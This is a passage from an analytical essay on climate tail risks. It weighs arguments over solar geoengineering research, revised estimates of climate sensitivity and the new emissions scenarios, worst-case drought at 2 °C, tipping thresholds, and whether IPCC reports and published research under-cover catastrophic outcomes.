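A government could cut emissions less even if no one in it became complacent. Many governments use economic models to compare the cost of reducing emissions with the damage avoided. Suppose damage grows with the cube of warming, roughly as in the median model that Ackva and colleagues cite, and an analyst adds half a degree of cheap cooling to a world heading for 3 °C. Each further fraction of a degree then does about 30 percent less damage, so the model produces a lower carbon price. The lower price would be justified if the cooling were certain to arrive, continue and have no side effects, but the danger is that governments would count on cooling that never came.

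Fossil fuel companies have a motive to promote solar geoengineering as an alternative to rapid emissions cuts. SRM360 thinks some interest groups will probably do this, as opponents of strict climate policy have already done with adaptation and carbon removal. In the 1990s, people worried that even talking about adaptation would weaken mitigation. Adaptation later became an accepted part of climate policy, and it is hard to tell whether emissions would have fallen faster without it.

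Merk and Wagner, whose results mostly favour the supporters of research, also warn that their experiments are a poor guide to politics. They suspect that what policymakers believe about public opinion, and what powerful interests want, could matter more. Experts also disagree about whether solar geoengineering would slow or speed up the move away from fossil fuels, according to informal surveys reported in SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*.

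Spending totals so far show no sign that geoengineering research deters mitigation. Climate finance roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to Climate Policy Initiative, while funding for solar geoengineering also rose. But climate finance might have grown slightly faster without the research, and even a very small effect could matter. A loss of 0.01 percent of mitigation finance would exceed the whole budget for solar geoengineering, and no survey or spending record could detect a change that small. The evidence makes a large public backlash against emissions cuts unlikely, but it can't show whether the research does more good than harm.

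### What opposition has stopped

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, is the best-known experiment to be abandoned after opposition. The researchers wanted to release up to about 2 kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing anything. They had not consulted the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region. The Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying it.

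The dust posed almost no physical danger. Opponents objected to the precedent and to researchers deciding to go ahead before asking the people who lived there. Some critics of the Harvard team nevertheless oppose a complete ban. The reply to Bodansky and Parker calls instead for properly regulated research shared among countries.

American state legislatures have gone further than the Swedish protesters, often for different reasons. Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Florida made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Legislators in many other states have introduced similar bills. Some supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the population. The bans have the same result as Biermann's second commitment,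 though this belief has little to do with his concern for poor countries. They also cover cloud seeding, a much older practice meant to produce rain or snow locally.

In December 2024 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming. They also advised the Commission to negotiate international rules, ensure that any research is rigorous and ethical, and review the evidence every five to ten years. This advice is close to the non-use campaign's position on deployment but far from its position on research.

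The opposition seems to have limited outdoor experiments more than budgets. SCoPEx had money and a balloon but no place to fly it. Most of the field's funding has arrived since 2021, even though the non-use campaign began in 2022. Deliberate restraint is therefore a good explanation for the tiny budgets of earlier decades, when scientists themselves avoided the subject, but a weaker one for today's growing budget.

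### Monitoring and impact research

Hardly any of these objections apply to other work on tail risks. An instrument that measures the Atlantic's currents can't substitute for cutting emissions. No world body has to decide how much to use it, and the planet doesn't suddenly warm if its funding ends. Biermann and colleagues explicitly exempt climate research, so a signatory to their agreement could fund all of ARIA's tipping-point programme.

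The objections might still have some force in two cases. A reliable warning that an ocean current was close to collapse could lead to calls for emergency cooling, and ARIA funds research on climate cooling as well as on tipping points. But the same warning could lead to faster emissions cuts, which Kemp and colleagues want their proposed treaty to achieve. Planning for famine is also a form of adaptation, so in principle it could make people more relaxed about warming, though few people would accept that as a reason not to plan.

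A donor persuaded by the non-use campaign would no longer consider solar geoengineering worth funding, but could still think that tipping-point forecasting, the ocean arrays and research on societal catastrophe are neglected.

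## How likely extreme warming is now, and how harmful moderate warming could be

People who disagree about spending on climate tail risks often disagree about how large those risks are. Recent research suggests that extreme warming is much less likely than Weitzman assumed in 2009, but this doesn't settle the dispute between Halstead and Kemp, who disagree mostly about how much harm moderate warming could do.

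### Climate sensitivity

For about forty years, scientists could say only that climate sensitivity was probably between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues narrowed the range in 2020 by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Each kind alone allows very high values, but for different reasons, so few high values fit all three. In a summary on the website Skeptical Science, they gave a best estimate slightly above 3 °C and a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1 °C. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 6 to 18 percent. According to a Carbon Brief guest post on ice-age evidence, their work played a key role in setting the IPCC's range of 2 to 5 °C.

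The upper end is hard to pin down because recent warming is weak evidence about it. Clouds can strengthen or weaken warming depending on which parts of the ocean warm most, which is known as the pattern effect. This effect also distorts evidence from the last ice age, when ice sheets over North America made the climate respond more strongly than it does to carbon dioxide today, so ignoring it leads to overestimates of modern climate sensitivity. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) corrects for the effect and, after adding other evidence, estimates climate sensitivity at 2.9 °C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. Cooper (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming*, also applied the correction to the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago, and found 2.8 °C, with a range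 of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

If Cooper is right, extreme warming is much less likely. With greenhouse gases at 700 ppm, a lognormal curve fitted to Cooper's range gives about a 1 percent chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C, compared with 11 percent for the range in Hausfather's comparison.

Other new evidence points to more warming. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the short-term response, the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8 °C. For its last assessment, scientists discounted models that had simulated more warming than thermometers recorded. Gyuleva's team argues that natural swings such as La Niña, which cools the surface of the Pacific, held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier studies used to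 test the models. The team filtered out those swings and then checked the models against satellite measurements, available since 2001, of the radiation entering and leaving the Earth.

Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* that the models that did well on both tests have a short-term response of about 2.25 °C, with a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. That implies 25 percent more warming from the same emissions. Gyuleva wants confirmation from other sources before being fully confident, and Drew Shindell of Duke University doubts that the radiation trends are a good test of a model. Estimates that include the record heat of 2023 and 2024 can still be near 1.8 °C.

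The two results are hard to reconcile. In the IPCC's best estimates, the short-term response is 60 percent of the long-run sensitivity. At that ratio, a response of 2.25 °C implies a sensitivity of 3.75 °C, which is near the top of Cooper's range.

More temperature readings won't soon settle how sensitive the climate is. Rovang's essay *Climate Sensitivity* describes simulations by Johan Rockström and colleagues of one middling emissions path at sensitivities of 3 and 4 °C. The two runs are only 0.18 °C apart in 2025, but the gap grows to about 0.6 °C by 2100 and 1.3 °C by 2300. On a path that cuts emissions to zero and then removes carbon from the air, Rovang expects the gap to shrink towards nothing.

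Rovang also cites an estimate of 4.8 °C from James Hansen and colleagues, who made no correction for the pattern effect. Values that high have lost support since 2020, but a sensitivity close to 4 °C is still a serious possibility.

### The new top scenario

Expectations about emissions have changed more than estimates of climate sensitivity. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy, and the recent path of emissions.

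The new top scenario, High, assumes that governments undo climate policies, countries cooperate less, and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly, perhaps because materials for batteries and solar panels run short. It is not a forecast of where current trends lead. Its economies burn considerably more fossil fuel than the deposits that companies could profitably extract today, but less than the estimated total in the ground. The Medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place and adds none.

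| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming by 2100, with 5–95% range | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Chance of more than 4 °C by 2100 | about 80% | about 13% | 3% |
| Chance of more than 4 °C by 2150 | | about 60% | about 25% |

These figures are Hausfather's, except the 80 and 13 percent, which come from fitting a lognormal curve to his temperature ranges. The same method gives 4 percent for Medium, close to his own estimate of 3 percent.

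Two early reports, Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* and Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, gave a slightly higher figure for High, about 3.5 °C by 2100. Both relied on placeholder emissions, and the final data, released in July, were lower. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calculates that fossil fuel emissions in High up to 2100 fell from 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 3,438 billion, less than half the 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5. The total for Medium fell by 18 percent. Pielke now puts High at about 3.4 °C. The choice of climate model probably accounts for some of the difference between 3.3 and 3.5 °C, because Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, had already found about 3.3 °C with the placeholder emissions.

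Warming of more than 4 °C by 2100 is still possible, according to the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the programme that coordinates the world's climate modelling. It could happen if climate sensitivity is well above 3 °C, or if forests and oceans absorb less carbon than expected. Adding the 25 percent from Gyuleva's result to the High scenario's 3.3 °C gives 4.1 °C. About 1.4 °C of that warming has already happened, and adding 25 percent only to the rest gives 3.8 °C.

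Part of the risk that seems to have disappeared has only moved into the next century, because the world keeps warming after 2100 under the High scenario. Hausfather finds about a 20 percent chance of passing 5 °C by 2150. Utrecht University expects High to reach, by around 2150, the temperature that the old top scenario reached in 2100. That now looks slightly too high, since a 60 percent chance of exceeding 4 °C implies a middle estimate only a little above 4 °C.

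### How much of the improvement is real

President Trump wrote in May 2026 that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, reply that the IPCC doesn't develop the scenarios and that RCP8.5 was a worst case, not a forecast. Some researchers had encouraged the confusion by describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

RCP8.5, which assumes a fivefold rise in coal use, was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy when modellers chose it. It leads to about 1.7 °C more warming by 2100 than today's policies do, but that gap exaggerates the progress because the world was probably never on such a path. Hausfather and colleagues use a more realistic comparison. They calculate that today's policies lead to about 2.8 °C, while the average of the scenarios without climate policy reaches about 3.5 °C.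 They therefore credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C, or roughly 40 percent of the 1.7 °C gap, and attribute the other 1 °C to how extreme RCP8.5 was.

They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. As a check, they cite Climate Action Tracker, which estimates the warming implied by actual policies. Its figure fell from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, which suggests slightly more progress than their 0.7 °C. They don't divide the 0.7 °C between policy and cheap renewables, which would be hard because government research and subsidies helped make solar power cheap.

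Detlef van Vuuren, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome. His co-author Chris Smith said that it was not implausible in 2010, but that the world has since curbed emissions enough to rule it out. Both can be right, because a worst case can be plausible without being likely.

Smith's point matters more for tail risk. The 0.7 °C measures how far the middle of the range has moved, but the size of the tail depends on how likely the highest paths were, which no one knows. Modellers publish scenarios to explore possibilities, not in proportion to their likelihood, so a scenario's place at the 90th percentile of those published did not mean it had a 10 percent chance of being exceeded.

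### How bad 2 °C could be

A lower temperature forecast is less reassuring if each degree does more harm than scientists thought. In The New York Times' *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* (2026), the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj welcomes the end of the highest scenario but adds that the risks at lower levels of warming often turn out worse than expected. The article cites a UN assessment that severe drought at 2 °C of warming could leave another 410 million city dwellers short of water. Hausfather and colleagues note that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risk at a given level of warming in all five broad categories it tracks.

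Such assessments mostly describe the average of many climate models. Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, asked how far a 2 °C world could depart from that average. They worked in four steps:

1. Choose a sector, a hazard that harms it, and the places that matter most. For food, they chose drought in the main growing regions for maize, wheat, soybeans and rice.
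2. In each model, find the first 30-year period that is at least 2 °C warmer than 1851–1900.
3. Average the change in the hazard over the chosen places, so that each model has a single number.
4. Rank the models by that number and treat roughly the top 10 percent as the worst case.

Each number comes from one simulated world, so all the droughts behind it could happen in the same climate. A map showing the worst result from any model at each location would mix results from different simulated worlds. Combining results this way makes the gap between the best and worst cases 80 to 290 percent too wide, depending on the sector.

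A year counts as a drought if the soil is as dry as in the driest fifth of preindustrial years, so the preindustrial frequency is 20 percent. At 2 °C, the average frequency across the growing regions is still about 20 percent in some models but more than 70 percent in others. In 10 of the 42 models, drought frequency at 2 °C is well above the average projection for 4 °C.

This doesn't mean that 2 °C is as dangerous as 4 °C. The average projections for 2 and 4 °C differ little compared with the disagreement among models at 2 °C, so the worst models at 2 °C can easily exceed the 4 °C average. It would be fairer to compare them with the worst models at 4 °C. But the result does show that a planner who knew exactly how much the world will warm would still know little about future drought in the places that grow most of its food.

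The 42 models are not a random sample of possible climates, so 10 out of 42 doesn't amount to a 24 percent chance. Bevacqua and colleagues want researchers to check whether the physical processes behind the driest results are realistic, and they note that many models show only very small changes. Dry soil also doesn't always mean a failed harvest, since irrigation and farming methods affect how much it damages crops. But the real worst case may be worse than anything the 42 models produce.

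The simulations used SSP5-8.5, a scenario that has been retired, but this doesn't undermine the finding. Bevacqua and colleagues chose it because it passes through every level of warming from 2 to 4 °C. When they repeated the 2 °C analysis with a lower-emissions scenario, the results were similar for every sector except fisheries.

The other sectors show smaller but still important differences. In densely populated areas, the heaviest five-day rainfall of the year increases by 4 to 15 percent at 2 °C, and the worst case exceeds the average projection for 3 °C. Fire weather in forests at 2 °C also exceeds its average projection for 3 °C in the four worst models. Projections of extreme heat in low-income countries vary less, because local heat depends more directly on global temperature than rainfall or soil moisture does. Bevacqua and colleagues think it unlikely that the worst cases for all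 five sectors they studied would happen together, although a very dry climate would probably harm several drought-sensitive sectors at once.

### Tipping thresholds

The same temperature range includes most of the tipping thresholds that Lenton and colleagues assess. They rate how confident they are that a system can tip under plausible conditions, not how likely it is to tip.

| Part of the Earth system | Warming at which it may tip | Confidence that it can tip |
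|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | about 1.2 °C | High |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4 °C | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3 °C | High |
| AMOC | around 2 °C | Medium |
| East Antarctic ice resting below sea level | 2–6 °C | High |
| East Antarctic ice resting above sea level | 6–10 °C | Medium |

Warming of 2.9 °C, the middle estimate for 2100 under today's policies, falls within or above every range except the last. Even the 1.8 °C expected under the Low scenario falls within the ranges for Greenland and West Antarctica. Retiring SSP5-8.5 therefore lowers the estimated risk most for East Antarctica and much less elsewhere.

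The ranges are wide enough to support very different conclusions. The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C, which may already be past Greenland's threshold or may be 2 °C short of it. Lenton and colleagues can't rule out a tipping point for the AMOC at today's temperature, but they have too few models and observations to say how likely one is.

Most ice sheets would take a very long time to collapse. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres, but losing it would take at least a thousand years. Slow systems can also survive temporarily crossing their thresholds if the world cools again soon enough. Crossing one could commit future generations to enormous losses, but it wouldn't by itself kill a quarter of humanity within decades, the test Kemp and colleagues set for a global catastrophe.

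An AMOC collapse is more relevant to that test because it could disrupt food supplies much sooner. It could also affect other systems, as the AMOC is involved in 45 percent of the interactions between tipping points that Lenton and colleagues assess. Most of these interactions make further tipping more likely, but a few make it less likely, and an AMOC collapse might help stabilise the southern Amazon. Monsoon disruption would affect the most people, but evidence that the Indian monsoon has a tipping point is limited.

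### How the tail has changed

There are now fewer paths to extreme warming. Even if the world were certain to follow the High scenario, the chance of more than 4 °C by 2100 would be about 13 percent. If High had a one-in-four chance and Medium three in four, it would be between 5 and 6 percent. Those scenario odds are invented, since Van Vuuren and colleagues assign none. Both warming estimates would be too low if Gyuleva is right about the climate's response, but a much higher chance would require emissions above High or a climate more sensitive than Hausfather's simulations assume.

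This supports Halstead and Ackva's view that cheap clean energy has already reduced the most extreme risks. It also means that dangers that arise only at very high carbon dioxide concentrations, such as the loss of low cloud, are a weaker reason for new spending than they were when much of the research focused on high-emissions scenarios.

The uncertainty about harm has not shrunk in the same way. Current policies are now expected to lead to 2 to 3 °C of warming, and at 2 °C, climate model projections for drought in the main growing regions range from almost no change to more than a tripling. Further emissions cuts would lower the risk, but they wouldn't show which projection is right. Kemp and colleagues' case for studying catastrophe therefore depends less than before on very high temperatures, and more on what a failed harvest or a weakened ocean current would do to a world only a degree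 or so warmer than today's.

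## Whether research and official assessments under-cover the worst outcomes

Kemp and colleagues call climate catastrophe dangerously underexplored. Some of their critics think catastrophic scenarios already get too much attention. Both sides rely on counts of words in IPCC reports, and both counts seem correct.

### Counting temperatures

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appeared in the IPCC's fifth assessment and three later special reports, then compared the counts with the probabilities of that much warming in *Climate Shock*. With greenhouse gases at 700 ppm, warming of 3 °C or more had about a two-thirds chance but made up just over 10 percent of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a 10 percent chance and made up less than 1 percent. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C.

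Some of those mentions came from the special report on 1.5 °C, which governments requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Excluding that report narrows the gap between the mentions and the probabilities but doesn't close it. The two match only if greenhouse gases settle at about 450 ppm, or at 550 ppm when the special report is excluded.

The IPCC covers very high warming even less than the count suggests, because many of the temperatures counted do not refer to global warming. Jehn's team checked the mentions between 5 and 10 °C by hand and found that the share referring to a change in global temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57 percent at 7 °C. The fifth assessment's report on impacts mentions 8 °C only three times, and one of those mentions is about the temperature that suits salmon.

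In a 2022 follow-up, Jehn's team extended the count to IPCC reports going back to the first assessment. The first four assessments covered warming above and below 2 °C about equally. The fifth shifted towards 2 °C and the sixth towards 1.5 °C, and only 14 percent of the temperatures mentioned in the sixth were above 2 °C. The Paris targets are the most likely cause of the shift. Better knowledge of climate sensitivity doesn't explain it, because the estimates narrowed at both ends. A focus on nearer dates, when the world will be cooler, doesn't explain it either, because the reports hadn't made that change.

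The probabilities are the weakest part of the 2021 comparison. Johannes Ackva pointed out to Jehn that they predate the Paris Agreement, and they describe eventual warming, not warming by 2100. A lognormal curve fitted to Hausfather's newer range for the Medium scenario, which keeps today's policies, gives a little over a 40 percent chance that warming will reach 3 °C by 2100, still about four times the share of mentions. At 6 °C the gap disappears, because the chance of that much warming by 2100 is far below 1 percent even in the High scenario. In the Low scenario, the chance of 3 °C is only about 1 percent, so anyone who expects that scenario could conclude that the IPCC mentions 3 °C too often.

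Coverage also may not need to match probability. Damage grows faster than temperature, which is a reason to study high warming more than its probability alone would suggest. But governments choosing between targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C need a detailed comparison of the two, even if they later miss both.

### Counting scenarios

*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) found that the emissions scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. Pielke's *How to Understand the New IPCC Report* found that they made up more than 40 percent in the sixth assessment's physical science volume. Both scenarios lead to more than 4 °C of warming by late in the century, and modellers have since dropped them as implausible.

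| What the researchers counted | Where | Share at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | Fifth assessment and three special reports | Just over 10% at 3 °C or more |
| Temperatures | Sixth assessment | 14% above 2 °C |
| Scenarios | Impact volumes, fifth and sixth assessments | About half RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 |
| Scenarios | Physical science volume, sixth assessment | More than 40% RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 |

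Pielke and Ritchie (2021) argue in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* that the highest scenarios became common mainly for technical reasons. One was continuity with the IPCC's first report in 1990, which had a "business as usual" scenario in which greenhouse gases passed 1,200 ppm by 2100. Keeping a scenario near that level let researchers compare results across decades. The other reason was that a very high and a very low scenario produce clearly different climates, so modellers can tell the effect of emissions from natural variation. Once the simulations existed, scientists studying crops or floods could use them too. Hausfather (2019) reported in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a sizeable portion of recent studies on future impacts had focused on RCP8.5.

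These reasons have little to do with an interest in catastrophe or with how likely the scenarios were. When the IPCC prepared a new set of scenarios for 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued for assigning them probabilities, because policy analysts would otherwise have to guess. Colleagues who thought such forecasts impossible won the argument, and without agreed probabilities nobody can say what share of attention a scenario should get.

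### How both counts can be right

Counting mentions of temperatures and counting mentions of scenarios can give very different results. In an invented example, an IPCC chapter on farming summarises a study that compares wheat yields in a very high scenario (RCP8.5) and a very low one. It mentions each scenario five times but gives no temperatures. Another chapter discusses the Paris targets and mentions 1.5 °C twenty times without naming a scenario. Across the two chapters, all twenty temperature mentions are low, but five of the ten scenario mentions are of the highest scenario available.

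John Halstead made a similar objection to Jehn's first paper. He replied with charts from an IPCC impact report on sea level, crop yields, floods, fire and other topics, which showed results for high-emissions scenarios, mostly RCP8.5. He argued that it was false to call warming of 3 °C or more "severely neglected", but that the phrase would have been fair for warming above 5 °C. He added that many studies combine RCP8.5 with a future in which poor countries stay poor. He considers the two incompatible, because an economy that grows so slowly would not produce such high emissions, so he thinks these studies overstate the impacts.

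Ackva suspected that the low temperatures in the count came mostly from discussions of policy targets. He suggested testing this by checking how often phrases such as "Paris Agreement" appear near a mention of 2 °C or less, and by counting only the volumes on climate science and impacts. Jehn's team has published the text it extracted, so anyone could run the first test.

Jehn accepted that newer estimates would shrink the gap but not that they would close it. He also said that the gap was larger in the reports on impacts, where Burgess and colleagues found that half the scenario mentions were of the highest scenarios. The two findings probably differ because impact chapters usually refer to high warming by the name of a scenario rather than by temperature. Jehn prefers temperatures because they determine the harm, and any one scenario can lead to a wide range of them.

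The two sides disagree less about where the research gap lies than their papers suggest. In reply to his critics, Jehn placed it mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C of warming. Burgess and colleagues want more work on plausible futures, and the high-end future they consider plausible has a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. Jehn's tally of scenarios also suggests a gap in the middle. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, mentions of the highest and lowest of the older scenarios each rose by about 10 percent, while mentions of RCP6.0, one of the two between them, fell. In 2025 he wrote that RCP8.5 was now practically impossible and that researchers still lacked a scenario matching the path governments were on. The new Medium scenario should help fill that gap.

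Researchers can fill part of the gap by using older simulations of the highest-emissions scenarios to study lower levels of warming, as Bevacqua and colleagues did. The method works for drought and rainfall, which respond quickly to warming, but less well for ice sheets, because less ice melts in a world that passes through 3 °C within a few years than in one that stays there for centuries.

### High warming and catastrophe

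Kemp and colleagues argue in their reply to Burgess that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scenario describes only emissions, and a study can use the highest one without assessing whether the effects would be catastrophic. A typical crop study, for example, estimates how much yields would fall but not whether the fall would cause a political crisis.

The same objection applies to the counts by Jehn and co-authors, including Luke Kemp, that Kemp and colleagues cite as better evidence. A page that mentions 4 °C may be about heat stress in cattle, while a study of how a moderate drought could start a war may mention no temperature. Neither side has counted studies of societal catastrophe, the kind of research that *Climate Endgame* proposed. The best evidence that such research is scarce is the judgment of people who have searched for it, including Halstead.

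Burgess and colleagues accept that researchers should explore unlikely catastrophes, including those that might occur at moderate warming, but they worry that more emphasis on implausible scenarios could crowd out work on likelier ones. This is a good argument against running more RCP8.5 simulations, which compete with that work for computers and researchers. It hardly applies to a study of food trade at 2.5 °C, which would satisfy both sides.

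They also think most people will be much richer by 2100. Even in the pessimistic economic future they consider, income per person more than doubles in most countries. The damage estimates they cite for moderate warming range from about 2 to 15 percent of world output. Kemp and colleagues answer that likely damages are the wrong basis for managing risk. Both points can be true, since a country can go through a famine and still be twice as rich by 2100.

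Burgess and colleagues also warn that fear of catastrophe has led to cruel and rash policies. In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasts of disastrous overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. They add that climate alarm may be harming young people's mental health, citing a survey in which 45 percent said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. The survey doesn't show that research on extreme scenarios caused the distress. The population example is more relevant, because governments acted on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. But careful research on worst cases can also show that a feared disaster is unlikely, as Halstead's work on the runaway greenhouse did. Kemp and colleagues suggest guarding against dangerous responses by involving citizens in formal deliberation about extreme risks.

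### Papers on 14 tipping elements

A tipping element is a part of the Earth system that has a tipping point, such as an ice sheet. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, measured how much researchers have written about 14 of them. The team worked in three steps:

1. It collected 130,922 English-language journal articles and reviews from 2000 to 2025.
2. Language models read the abstracts and picked out 20,736 records that directly addressed one of the 14 elements.
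3. The models then marked the records that dealt with tipping dynamics, meaning abrupt change, self-reinforcing change, alternative stable states, or limits on reversing a change.

Two members of the team labelled sets of papers independently to test the models' answers, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

| Tipping element | Records, 2000–2025 | Share of all records | Records on tipping dynamics |
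|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 4,141 | 20.0% | |
| Barents Sea winter ice | 224 | 1.1% | |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 139 | 0.7% | 22 |
| East Antarctic ice resting below sea level | 56 | 0.3% | |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | | 3.1% | 53 |
| AMOC | | | 491 |
| Warm-water coral reefs | | | 168 |

Wang and colleagues found that systems with low warming thresholds do not consistently get more attention. Abrupt permafrost thaw, the subpolar gyre and the West Antarctic ice sheet could all tip at relatively low warming, but all three have few papers compared with the Greenland ice sheet. The gyre is a rotating system of currents south of Greenland, and it would tip if cold, dense water stopped sinking there. Wang and colleagues note that papers on the AMOC often cover the gyre too, so the gyre's measured share of papers is probably too low.

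However, the case for studying a system depends on how much harm crossing its threshold would do, as well as how low the threshold is. Wang and colleagues didn't compare attention with harm. The attention to Greenland and the AMOC looks more sensible when harm is considered, since a collapse of either would do very great harm.

Only 8.1 percent of the records, or about 1,700, dealt with tipping dynamics. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of such work on permafrost and coral to a reluctance to study uncertain futures with very bad consequences. Their data can't show that this reluctance is the cause, and they list other possible reasons for the uneven attention, including how easy a system is to observe and which disciplines have traditionally studied it.

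The 8.1 percent is also hard to judge without knowing what share would be enough. A paper on how fast a glacier flows may never mention tipping, but researchers need such measurements to estimate the glacier's tipping threshold. The models processed only abstracts, so they would have missed papers that discuss irreversible change only in the main text. Some researchers also avoid the vocabulary of tipping points on principle. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term oversimplifies complicated systems and conveys urgency without giving a useful basis for action. The models searched for the underlying ideas as well as the term, so avoidance of the term probably explains only part of the low figure.

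Of the 139 records on abrupt permafrost thaw, 22 (16 percent) dealt with tipping dynamics, about twice the overall rate. This percentage alone can mislead because, although researchers who work on abrupt thaw are more willing than most to discuss tipping, there are few of them. A funder who wanted more work on this risk would need to expand the field, whereas for a well-studied ice sheet it might be enough to ask existing teams to study tipping.

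Wang's co-author Timothy Lenton led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* and co-wrote Kemp's reply to Burgess. His involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, and the team has published its search terms, prompts and results for others to check.

### Tipping points in IPCC assessments

The IPCC has listed the risk of large, sudden shifts in the Earth system among its five main "reasons for concern" since its third assessment in 2001. The sixth assessment discussed tipping points in many chapters and gave them a box in the physical science volume's technical summary. In most cases it reported low confidence that the events would occur, partly because there was so little evidence.

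The IPCC's *Options for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2024) records that 18 countries suggested a special report on topics related to tipping points after a call for priorities in October 2023. The IPCC's member governments decided against it, but they had decided to produce no special report except one on cities, so the decision is weak evidence of their view of tipping points in particular. The scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups instead proposed a meeting of 60 experts and requested 140,400 Swiss francs for it.

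The IPCC's seventh assessment will be its first to devote a chapter to abrupt changes, unlikely events with large impacts, and tipping points. *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* lists it as one of ten chapters in the physical science volume. The chapter will cover how reversible these changes are, where their thresholds lie, and what might give early warning of them, along with physical consequences that matter to people, such as shifts in rainfall. Hunger and political collapse belong in the volume on impacts, so the chapter alone won't provide the integrated assessment of catastrophe that Kemp and colleagues want.

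The proposed meeting became a joint workshop of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and the IPCC, held over three days in Paris in November 2025. Its report, WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), gives the participants' views, which the IPCC has not reviewed or endorsed. The participants recommended dropping the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" because it wrongly suggests that the IPCC has worked out the likelihood and found it low. They preferred to speak of events with "high impact potential" whose probability is not well known.

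Several of their other recommendations bear on the argument between Kemp and Burgess. They want the IPCC to compare worlds in which a system has passed a tipping point with worlds in which it hasn't, and to trace how a physical change could spread through food supplies and economies. They also want climate scientists to organise assessments by harm to society instead of by temperature scenario. Assessments could then cover catastrophic outcomes at any level of warming, without assuming very high emissions.

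The workshop report also attributes the small number of papers on some topics to gaps in models and observations. Current Earth system models don't represent how ice sheets interact with ocean circulation, and they represent abrupt permafrost thaw poorly or not at all. Satellite records of the ice sheets go back only to the 1990s, and scientists still have limited observations of the Southern Ocean's overturning circulation.

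### From papers to money

A count of papers is weak evidence about budgets because modelling costs much less than measurements at sea. If one field publishes ten papers that cost $50,000 each and another publishes one that cost $5 million, the second field has spent ten times as much despite publishing fewer papers.

Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them. ARIA began its tipping-point programme in 2025, the last year in Wang's data, so the count includes almost no papers from one of the largest investments in the field.

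IPCC reports reflect budgets less directly than published research does. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC only reviews what others publish. How often a word appears in its reports therefore depends not only on what researchers study, but also on what governments ask for and what IPCC authors choose to summarise.

Absolute paper counts are more informative than percentages here. Researchers have published an average of about five papers a year on abrupt permafrost thaw, and fewer than one a year on its tipping dynamics. If research has logarithmic returns, a few more papers would add far more to that field than to research on Greenland's ice, which has averaged about 160 a year. Separately, the workshop participants found abrupt thaw missing from the main climate models, so permafrost is probably a real gap in knowledge.

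Underfunding is only one possible cause of that gap. Abrupt thaw may also be hard to measure in remote places or hard to simulate, in which case another million dollars might achieve less than we would expect from the small number of papers. Searching grant databases for the 14 tipping elements, as *The misallocation of climate research funding* did for the social sciences, would show how much funders already spend on each.

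## What an extra dollar of tail work would buy

A small budget is a reason to spend more only if the extra money would achieve a lot. The usual shortcut for estimating this is to assume logarithmic returns, which works reasonably well within a research field but poorly for comparing research with wind farms.

### Where logarithmic returns come from

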